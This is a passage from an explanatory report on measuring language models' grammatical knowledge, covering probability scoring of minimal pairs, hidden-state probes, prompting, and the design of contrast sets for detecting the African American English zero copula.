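"On" is ten times as probable after "He is" (0.02) as after "He" (0.002). But the longer sentence's probability also includes the probability of "is" after "He", which is 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.02 gives 0.001, half of 0.002, so the sentence without "is" has the higher total probability.

One correction is to divide the total by the number of subtokens, which gives the mean log-probability. Another is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which Pauls and Klein proposed in 2012. It also subtracts the log of each subtoken's overall frequency, so that a sentence doesn't lose merely for containing rare words like "dollar":

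$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) - \log p(t_i) \big)$$

For the invented figures, the three scores are:

| Score | With "is" | Without "is" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −22.62 | −21.93 | Without "is" |
| Mean | −3.23 | −3.65 | With "is" |
| SLOR | 3.53 | 3.47 | With "is" |

So the formula alone can decide which sentence scores higher, and the corrected score is not always better. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 open models on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs. Some pairs tested the vocative, the form a name takes when you address someone ("Oleh" becomes "Olezhe"). The vocative forms were on average half a subtoken longer than the ordinary ones. Switching from the sum to the mean raised accuracy on these pairs from 15.3 to 32.3 percent, but lowered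 it on all five other phenomena, for example from 77.3 to 64.9 percent on expressions copied from Russian. It is sensible to report both scores, as this paper does, or to use pairs of equal length.

### Messages and errors

Probability can work as a test of grammar for pairs of sentences, although it seems a poor one because a sentence can be improbable without being ungrammatical. Chomsky's example from 1957 was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had reason to say but English speakers recognise as well formed. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why probability can still work for pairs.

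In their account, a speaker starts with a message *m* and usually puts it into words correctly (*g* = 1), but sometimes makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Let ε be the small probability of an error. A grammatical sentence *s* is then about as probable as its message. An ungrammatical sentence *s′* that is one error away has to pay for the error as well:

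$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \log A$$

*A* allows for the number of different errors the speaker could have made and for other messages that could have produced the same string. If the two sentences convey the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes log *P*(*m*) and leaves only the penalty for the error. If they convey different messages, the difference in log *P*(*m*) remains and can easily be larger than that penalty.

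Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and this outweighs the agreement error.

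They therefore define a minimal pair by meaning as well as form. The ungrammatical sentence must very probably be a failed attempt at the message of the grammatical one, and exactly one error must separate them. "The moon emerge" is more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges" than for "The moons emerge", so it should be paired with the first. (Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings. That count includes "The moons emerge" with "The moon emerge", which their definition seems to rule out.)

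They tested three predictions on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English and two smaller models for Chinese. If the message matters, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be positively correlated. The probabilities were, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning.

The second prediction was that pairs with a larger gap in probability would also have a larger gap in people's acceptability ratings. This held in both languages. In English, the link also weakened for pairs with less similar meanings, but it did not clearly do so in Chinese.

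The third prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up. Three invented pairs show how this can happen:

| Pair | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Short and ordinary | −20 | −23 |
| Longer | −30 | −33 |
| Long and unusual | −40 | −43 |

The model gets all three pairs right. But if you compare every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, the grammatical sentence scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, for a ROC-AUC of 0.67. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. The English models got about 80 percent of pairs right, but their ROC-AUC on the pooled sentences was never above 0.75. Of the five formulas Hu and colleagues tried, mean log-probability and SLOR did best.

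### Do people need a comparison sentence?

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) objected to scoring pairs because people can judge a sentence by itself. If a model needs the comparison, they argued, it already differs from people. They also argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, a threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones.

Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold can exist. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, and their probability shrinks as they get longer, so infinitely many of them will be less probable than any given ungrammatical sentence. The overlap therefore follows from what probability measures and doesn't show that the model lacks grammatical knowledge. They add that a fair test has to suit the system being tested, and that language models learn to predict text rather than to judge it.

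The reply shows that a threshold on raw probability isn't necessary. It doesn't show that a model can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, as people can, because comparing sentences within pairs doesn't test that ability.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, approached the question from another side. They compared 50 ordinary sentences with four altered versions of each, and measured how much less probable the alterations were in eight models. One ordinary sentence was "John was craving a glass of cold water". The altered versions ended in:

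- "cold beer", which is grammatical but less frequent
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is odd but possible
- "cold laptops", which makes no sense

In all eight models, sentences like "cold laptops" caused a significantly larger drop in probability than "water cold", which should have caused the largest drop if probability measured grammar. For seven models, "water cold" did not differ significantly from "cold tears", and for the eighth, "cold tears" caused the larger drop.

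This is good evidence that a low probability doesn't prove a sentence is ungrammatical. It is much weaker evidence against minimal pairs, because "cold laptops" changes the message, and Hu and colleagues' account predicts a large drop there. Leivada and colleagues respond that minimal pairs are designed so that only grammar can cause the difference. That is true, and it means somebody has to know which sentence is ungrammatical before the test begins. Their test covered only one kind of grammatical error, reversed word order. They acknowledge that this order is correct in languages such as Spanish, which the models had probably also learned.

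### Swapped n-grams usually change the message

CGEdit sets are poorly suited to this kind of scoring. The published set has "He on the last five" as a positive and "He was on the dollar" as a negative. The two differ in tense and in what they say about the money, so a difference in their probabilities mostly reflects a difference in meaning. "He was on the five dollar" is closer to the seed, but it is a correct sentence about the past, not an ungrammatical sentence about the present.

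The labels also don't suit probability scoring, because they record whether a feature is present rather than whether the sentence is acceptable. A model could give every negative a higher probability than its seed whether it had detected all the zero copulas or none of them.

A few swaps would qualify, such as replacing "on the five" with "the on five" to produce "He the on five dollar bill". This keeps the original's words and length, and the intended message is easy to guess. But the pair tests word order in a prepositional phrase, not the zero copula. For other swaps, a researcher could use Hu and colleagues' rough measure of similar meaning, the distance between the two sentences' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and drop the pairs that are too far apart. This measure would probably be less reliable for CGEdit's strings, which are short and sometimes broken.

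### Reading grammaticality from hidden states

A model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes when making a prediction, may contain information about grammar that its probabilities obscure. Researchers test this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. A probe scores each sentence without comparing it to another.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) created training data without human labels by damaging 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg's books. For each sentence, a program inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled a stretch of five words and punctuation marks. For example, shuffling changed "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" to "It was of you to make jolly up your mind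 to come".

They assumed that every original sentence was grammatical and every damaged version ungrammatical. They then trained a linear probe, with the same form as one head of the BERT detector, on the hidden state at the last subtoken, which was usually a punctuation mark.

They did this for six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and tested the probes on English sentences that linguists had labelled or designed. For all six models, the probe got more BLiMP pairs right than mean log-probability did. The gain was about 13 points for Gemma-2-9B (from 75 to 88 percent) but only about one point for OLMo-3-7B. The probe's advantage was usually larger when sentences were scored individually instead of in pairs. On CoLA, which consists of single sentences, Gemma-2-9B's ROC-AUC rose from about 0.64 to 0.80.

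To check whether the probe was detecting strange content instead of bad grammar, Wang and colleagues tried it on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than probability on these pairs, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to plausibility.

Probes trained only on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. In Dutch, the better method depended on the measure:

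| Model | Pairs right: probability | Pairs right: probe | ROC-AUC: probability | ROC-AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% | 69% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Probability did better than the probe on pairs in all four models, and the probe did better once the pairs were split up. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, since pairing removes the differences between messages that otherwise make probability less reliable. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. In Chinese, the probe did better on pairs too.

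Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, obtained similar results with an even simpler probe. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then scored new sentences along the difference between the two averages. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP with 25 models. On pairs, probability scored up to 13.4 points higher than the probe in small models, but up to 6.9 points lower in larger ones.

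They also checked whether the probe was merely detecting improbable sentences. They fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This is the best evidence so far that the hidden states distinguish grammaticality from probability, but it doesn't show that the models use the distinction when they produce text.

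### What wrong labels can do here

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 of the original sentences and 5,000 of the damaged ones. It judged 93.72 percent of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. If that figure is about right, roughly one damaged sentence in 16 has the wrong label. Deleting an adjective, for example, often leaves a grammatical sentence. They report exactly the same percentage of originals as acceptable, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

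Scattered mistakes like these matter much less among tens of thousands of training sentences than in a small CGEdit set. They can't explain the good results on BLiMP and CoLA, because those labels come from elsewhere. If anything, random mistakes in the training data would have lowered the probe's scores.

The same mistakes would matter more in a test, where even a perfect judge would score only about 94 percent.

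Mistakes that all go in one direction are more serious. Suppose the program deletes only "is" from "He is on the five dollar bill". The result is a correct AAE sentence, but it gets the label "ungrammatical". The originals, which come from newspapers and published books, probably contain few zero copulas labeled "grammatical" to offset this. A model used to check the labels may well classify the sentence as ungrammatical too, so the check wouldn't reveal the problem. More data doesn't help, because it would repeat the same mistake. This probe is therefore unsuitable for judging AAE.

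A probe for the presence of a feature would need different labels, which CGEdit could provide. With Li and Kim's method, a researcher would average the hidden states of the positives and negatives separately, then test the resulting direction on contrast sets from other seeds. This would measure whether hidden states distinguish sentences with a zero copula from similar ones without it, regardless of which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

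### Asking the model

Asking a language model which sentence is better is a different test, because the model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned about grammar and answer in the right form.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing a model. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The two methods often disagreed. Across four tasks, direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as prompts, and agreement fell as the task and the prompt became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant grammatical knowledge.

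Their models were Flan-T5 and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now mainly of historical interest. Babarytskyi and colleagues repeated the comparison in Ukrainian with somewhat newer open models. They labelled the two sentences A and B and asked about each pair twice, switching the order the second time. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5 percent of pairs, because they nearly always chose the same letter.

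Four models, all trained to follow instructions, passed the 60 percent consistency threshold. For three, accuracy did not differ significantly between prompting and probability. The fourth, Gemma-3-4B, judged 10.4 percent of pairs correctly only when scored by probability and 6.9 percent only when prompted. So the gap that Hu and Levy found can be small in models that follow instructions well.

The untuned Gemma-3-12B was consistent on only 19 percent of pairs but had a prompted accuracy of 84.6 percent. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the model's preference for one letter, but they averaged its scores over both orders, which cancels a constant preference. Suppose being labelled A adds 4 points to a sentence's score and being correct adds 1. The correct sentence then leads by 5 when it is A and trails by 3 when it is B, for an average lead of 1. The scores therefore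 contain some information about grammar, even though a single prompt would mostly return the preferred letter.

Wang and colleagues also tried prompts with a few worked examples. Their probes were more accurate than the prompts on every English test set, but their models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, which put the prompts at a disadvantage. Users of closed models often can't get the probabilities or hidden states that the other methods need, so they can only use prompts.

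### Why "He on the five dollar bill" gets a low probability

Hu and colleagues treat the choice between two correct wordings as part of the message. In AAE, "He is on the five dollar bill" and "He on the five dollar bill" are both correct, so the difference in their probabilities depends on how often writers choose each one.

If 1 percent of a model's training text is in AAE, and AAE writers omit "is" in half of the places where they could, then the zero copula appears in 0.5 percent of all such places. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give "He is on the five dollar bill" about 199 times the probability of "He on the five dollar bill". It would prefer the first sentence because AAE is rare in its training text, even if it had learned exactly where AAE speakers omit the verb.

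The nearest evidence is from Ukrainian. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested 16 multilingual models, which gave the standard vocative the higher probability in only 7.9 percent of pairs. Further training on Ukrainian text raised one model's accuracy from 26.7 to 56.0 percent, or to 95.0 percent when measured by mean log-probability. Such training helped much less where Ukrainians often write the nonstandard form. For "raise a question", the standard phrase got the higher probability 16 percent of the time in the multilingual models and 25 percent in the Ukrainian ones. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this to how common the nonstandard phrase is in journalism, although they didn't count it in a corpus.

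A model can also recognise a form but give it a low probability. One of the Ukrainian models picked the standard sentence 98.6 percent of the time when asked, but gave it the higher probability in only 88.6 percent of pairs. So in at least a tenth of the pairs, it identified the standard sentence but gave the other one a higher probability. De Timmerman and colleagues' results for AAE, described earlier, are consistent with this.

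A fairer test of whether a model has learned the AAE rule would compare dropping "is" with dropping "am", which the rule forbids. The following difference should be positive:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{He on the five dollar bill})}{P(\text{He is on the five dollar bill})} - \log \frac{P(\text{I on the five dollar bill})}{P(\text{I am on the five dollar bill})}$$

AAE's rarity in the training text lowers the first ratio but not the second, so having little AAE in that text could still hide the effect. Putting a few lines of AAE conversation before each sentence would help, because it could raise the probability the model assigns to the speaker continuing in AAE. The test would also need many predicates, since "He on the" could be more common than "I on the" for reasons unrelated to the copula.

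## How a model can pass without detecting the feature

A rule that looks for two words gets a perfect score on the set that Masis and colleagues published for "He on the five dollar":

| Sentence | Zero copula | Contains "He on" | Contains "dollar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He on the five dollar | present | yes | yes |
| He on the last five | present | yes | no |
| He on the five | present | yes | no |
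| on the other five dollar | absent | no | yes |
| He was on the dollar | absent | no | yes |
| on the five dollar | absent | no | yes |

Even a rule that labels a sentence negative whenever it contains "dollar" gets five of the six right, although the word is unrelated to the copula.

Small sets often have such cues. Suppose a cue is unrelated to the label and occurs in each sentence with a probability of one half. It will separate three positives from three negatives perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 32. With 50 independent cues of this kind, the chance that at least one does so is

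$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{50} \approx 0.80$$

Five sets per feature make such accidents much rarer, but only if the seeds differ.

More varied sentences defeat the rule, though each one leaves a slightly more complicated rule standing:

| Added sentence | Zero copula | Rule that it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| You a genius | present | Positive if it contains "he on" |
| Is he on the five dollar bill? | absent | The same rule, ignoring capitals |
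| He got on the bus | absent | Positive if it has a subject and no form of "be" |
| He on the bus that was late | present | Positive if it has a subject and no verb |

A rule that gets all of these right has to check whether a verb belongs to a particular subject, which is close to detecting the feature. CGEdit's swaps are too local to produce this variety, so the seeds have to vary in their subject, the kind of predicate and the position of the missing copula.

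### Local word statistics

An n-gram model can use only nearby words, so running one on the same items shows how well a model can do with those words alone. Warstadt and colleagues did this for BLiMP with a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens. It got 61.2 percent of the pairs right, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 81.5 percent for GPT-2. It did best on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" against "broken", at 79.5 percent. When an adjective came between "that" and its noun, as in "that nice man", the 5-gram model's accuracy fell by about 35 points, while the neural models lost only three to five. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word statistics alone probably can't solve BLiMP. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark in several languages for words like "ever" that normally need a negative or similar context, reports a similar n-gram average of 63.2 percent.

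A benchmark's average score can hide individual paradigms that require no grammar. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms. The rules averaged 84.35 percent accuracy, higher than GPT-2, and solved 14 paradigms perfectly. For several paradigms, the rule was to choose the sentence without the word "ever", and for others it was to choose the shorter sentence.

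These rules are weaker evidence against language models than they seem. The researchers wrote them knowing which sentence in each pair was right, whereas a model scored by probability doesn't train on BLiMP's labels for the test. A detector trained on a contrast set, however, learns from labels and can pick up this kind of rule, so one-word cues are a more serious problem for CGEdit than for BLiMP.

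Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also tested BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on about five million words of speech to children. A 5-gram model of words or of parts of speech, trained on the same text, beat BabyBERTa on 21 or 23 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms (the paper gives both figures). On 2,391 pairs from a linguistics journal and a textbook, a 3-gram model did about as well as BabyBERTa, but it had trained on 100 million words.

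Hu and colleagues object that studies like this one don't control tightly for meaning and so may understate models' grammatical ability. In a similar collection, they found a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall" paired with one about a submarine that "emerged an abrupt emergence". A model may score the wrong sentence higher there because of its topic. Such noise pulls the accuracy of both kinds of model towards 50 percent and could hide a real difference between them. The objection is reasonable for the journal and textbook pairs, but it doesn't explain why simple rules solve so many BLiMP paradigms.

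For a trained detector, the matching control is a simple classifier that receives only the 1-, 2- and 3-grams in each sentence. The builder trains it on the same sentences as the detector and tests both on the same held-out sets. If the simple classifier scores as well as the detector, a model can pass the sets without detecting the grammatical feature.

### Common and rare words

BLiMP's sentences mostly use common words. A model could prefer "these books" to "this books" because the first phrase is frequent, without having learned that "these" needs a plural. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this by regenerating all 67 paradigms with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, making 67,000 pairs for each band. One pair contrasts "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" with "This taxonomy alters this dealerships".

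They scored seven open models that had no instruction tuning. They also extracted related content words from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, and looked up whether each combination occurred in COCA, a large corpus of American English:

| Version | Occurrences of each word per million | Combinations missing from COCA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | Not controlled | 9.3% | 79.7% |
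| Common words | 3 to 320 | 17.7% | 77.5% |
| Rare words | 0.25 to 1.6 | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very rare words | 0.016 to 0.16 | 86.3% | 76.0% |

Almost all the familiar combinations disappeared, yet accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. This is good evidence that these models don't depend mainly on having seen the content words together. The models could still be using cues from function words and endings, because "these" and the plural "-s" are as common as before.

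The effect of very rare words varied between paradigms. They lowered accuracy by 14.1 points in one that tests passives. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. In a paradigm that tests agreement across a relative clause, very rare words raised accuracy by 9.1 points. One of its sentences begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", where the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb. Rare nouns reduce that bias, so common words can also lower a model's accuracy.

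Some of the decline came from pairs that people found unclear. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs, mostly from paradigms where the models had declined. In those paradigms, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6 percent with common words to 32.5 percent with very rare ones. When they kept only pairs that at least two judges answered as intended, the models' decline on a yes-or-no question shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

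The frequency bands come from general word counts, not from each model's training text. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) sorts BLiMP pairs by how often their words occur in BabyLM, a pair of small training collections. The counts are exact for any model trained on those collections, but BLiMP's pairs are spread very unevenly across the resulting bins.

A CGEdit user can run a small version of the same control by making each set twice, once with common words and once with rarer ones (for example, the pair "He on the gurney" and "He was on the gurney"). A detector that works only on the sets with common words has probably learned particular phrases.

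### Traces of the editing

The "dollar" cue exists because of where the program makes its edits. Swaps that preserve the zero copula mostly change the end of this seed, so both generated positives lost "dollar", while all three negatives kept it.

*Competency Problems* (2021) assumes that in a language-understanding task no single property of the input should carry information about the label. That assumption fits the zero copula but not "finna", because that word is itself the feature. The paper also derives conditions that local edits must meet to keep single properties from predicting the label.

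A simple check for a balanced set is to count how many sentences contain a word (*n*) and how many of those are positive (*k*):

$$z = \frac{2k - n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the sentences are independent, *z* usually lies between −2 and 2 for a word unrelated to the label. "Dollar" occurs in four of the six sentences, and one of those four is positive, so *z* is −1, but four sentences are too few to support a conclusion. If 25 of 100 sentences containing the word were positive, *z* would be −5, and the builder should add positive sentences that contain it.

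Another trace is that the program leaves the seed unedited. A detector that recognised edited sentences and labelled them all negative would get four of the six sentences right, because two of the five edited sentences are positive. If the program had supplied only negatives, that detector would get every sentence right. The shuffled negatives that Masis and colleagues tried had this weakness, which may be one reason the detectors trained on them did worst.

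Odd joins between an inserted n-gram and the rest of the sentence can also become a cue. "The on five dollar" sounds wrong to speakers of any variety of English. If strings like this are more common among the negatives, a detector can score well by rejecting anything odd. Allowing ungrammatical sentences under both labels, as CGEdit does, helps only if they are about equally common under each.

To control for these traces, the builder can match each negative with a positive that has an edit of the same size, in the same place where possible:

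| Edit to "He on the five dollar" | Feature removed | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a word after "He" | He was on the five dollar | He still on the five dollar |
| Delete a word | on the five dollar | He on the dollar |
| Replace a word | was on the five dollar | He on the other dollar |

If the detector's score drops as much for "He still on the five dollar" as for "He was on the five dollar", it is responding to the inserted word, not the copula.

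### Test items seen in training

BLiMP has been public since 2019 and the CGEdit sets since 2022, so newer language models may have trained on them. How much this helps depends on the scoring method. If the training data included both sentences of a pair, both probably become more likely, so comparing their probabilities gives much the same result. A model prompted for a label, however, could reproduce the one in its training data.

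The closest evidence on memorisation comes from White and Arase, who compared the original BLiMP with their new pairs that also use common words. Six of the seven models did worse on the new pairs, and the median drop was 1.6 points. The losses were concentrated in a few paradigms, whereas memorising the benchmark would probably have affected most of them. Memorisation therefore seems to explain little of those models' scores. The comparison doesn't measure its effect exactly, because the new pairs also differ in vocabulary and in how the program generates them.

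New items are the best control, and CGEdit can generate them with little effort. A builder can keep some seeds private and generate test sets from them. The test sets should also use replacement n-grams that never appeared in training. CGEdit may generate "was on the" for many seeds because the phrase is so common, so a detector that has learned to associate it with negative examples could do well on new seeds too.

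The original experiment has a milder overlap. Masis and colleagues took their n-grams from the corpora they tested the detectors on, so the training sentences contained some of those corpora's most frequent phrases. This is no problem for a linguist who wants to search the same corpus, but the test results may overstate how well the detector would work on another one. Counting n-grams in half of the interviews and testing on the other half would show how much the overlap affects the results.

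### A crossed design

In a crossed design, each word occurs under both labels. The following four sentences use the same six words:

| Sentence | Zero copula | Contains "he on" | Contains "he is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus he on is new | present | yes | no |
| The bus he is on new | present | no | yes |
| Is he on the new bus | absent | yes | no |
| He is on the new bus | absent | no | yes |

The copula is missing after "he" in the first sentence and before "new" in the second. A rule that ignores word order must give all four sentences the same label, so it gets two right. Rules based on "he on" or "he is" also get two right, and sentence length does not distinguish the sentences.

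A model could still pass by relying on other cues. Both positives begin with "The bus" and end in "new", while neither negative does. Adding "The bus he is on is new" as another negative means that neither cue separates the positives from the negatives, but the builder still needs similar groups with other words. An AAE speaker should check the positives first, because a sentence can fit the definition without being natural.

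Crossing can reveal that a model favours one word whether or not it is correct, as two paradigms in BLiMP show. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", "what" is correct and "that" would be wrong. If the verb has its own object, as in "Brett knew that many waiters find books", the correct word is "that". BabyBERTa got 90.9 percent of pairs right in the paradigm where "that" is correct, but only 29.1 percent in the one where the question word is. Together, the scores suggest that the model mostly favoured "that" in both, although the first score alone would look like mastery. Warstadt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in all their models and advise using several paradigms before drawing conclusions about any one grammatical concept.

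Repeating a structure with different words is another useful check. In the collection that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues took from the journal and the textbook, each structure has eight versions. Within a structure, people's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554, so the neural scores depended more on word choice than people's ratings did. But a 3-gram model's scores varied by only 0.331, so consistent scores don't prove that a model detects grammar.

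### Testing on real speech

A detector can pass all these tests and still recognize a feature in too few contexts to work well on conversation. For example, a detector that found zero copulas only between a pronoun and "on" might achieve perfect precision at 100 on CORAAL.

Recall is more informative, especially if the researcher reports it separately for each kind of subject and predicate. If most of the zero copulas a detector missed had noun predicates, like "You a genius", the training set would need more examples of that kind.

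This check takes a lot of reading. At the rate of about 3.5 percent that Dunlap and McCoy found in CORAAL, a researcher would have to read about 2,900 random sentences to find 100 zero copulas. Reading only the sentences that the detector flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the zero copulas that the detector missed.

### What a pass or a failure supports

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A mislabelled sentence shows that the model's boundary between positive and negative is in the wrong place there, but a perfect score covers only the sentences tested. Replacing one word of "He on the five dollar" with any of 3,000 common words gives about 15,000 neighbours, and the published set contains five variants. Contrast consistency requires every answer to be right, so adding sentences can lower it but never raise it. A score on six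 sentences is therefore an upper limit for the whole neighbourhood. Gardner and colleagues point out that ordinary test sets can't prove that a model is right either.

A perfect score is statistical evidence of a low error rate only if the sentences are a random sample. A detector that was wrong on a tenth of all sentences would get all 30 sentences in a random sample right only about 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). But the 30 sentences in five CGEdit sets are far from random, because they come from five seeds and the labeller has dropped the ambiguous candidates.

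Failures need checking too. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is misplaced only if the label is right and the scoring method suits the model. If the test compares the probabilities of two sentences, the sentences must also convey nearly the same message.

A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring method. In White and Arase's tests, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B got 58.9 percent of pairs right by sentence probability, but 88.3 percent when they asked it about each sentence separately and compared the probabilities of "yes". The smaller, untuned Gemma-4-E4B got 77.3 percent by sentence probability and 52.9 percent by comparing "yes" probabilities. Either model would seem to have learned little grammar if tested only with the method that suited it less.

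| Outcome | What it supports | Rival explanation to exclude first |
|---|---|---|
| The detector gets all its training sentences right | It can fit these labels | It memorised them or learned a cue like "He on" |
| It also passes with new seeds and new n-grams | What it learned carries over to similar sentences | All the seeds share a cue, such as a pronoun subject |
| An n-gram classifier does equally well | The items don't require grammar | The items are so easy that both score near 100 percent, which hides a real difference |
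| The detector passes and the n-gram classifier is near chance | The detector uses more than short word sequences | A simple rule about sentence length or word position also works |
| It passes a crossed design | No single word explains the result | A remaining cue, such as the first word, predicts the label |
| Its score drops after an edit that keeps the feature | It responds to the edit itself | The edit made the sentence ambiguous |
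| Its accuracy falls on rare words | It depends on knowledge of particular words | People can't judge those sentences either |
| A language model does worse on new items than on published ones | It may have seen the published items | The new items are harder |
| It passes the sets but misses examples in real speech | Its rule is too narrow | The transcripts or their labels contain mistakes |
| It fails a particular pair or sentence | Its boundary is misplaced there | The label is wrong, the messages differ or the scoring method is unsuitable |
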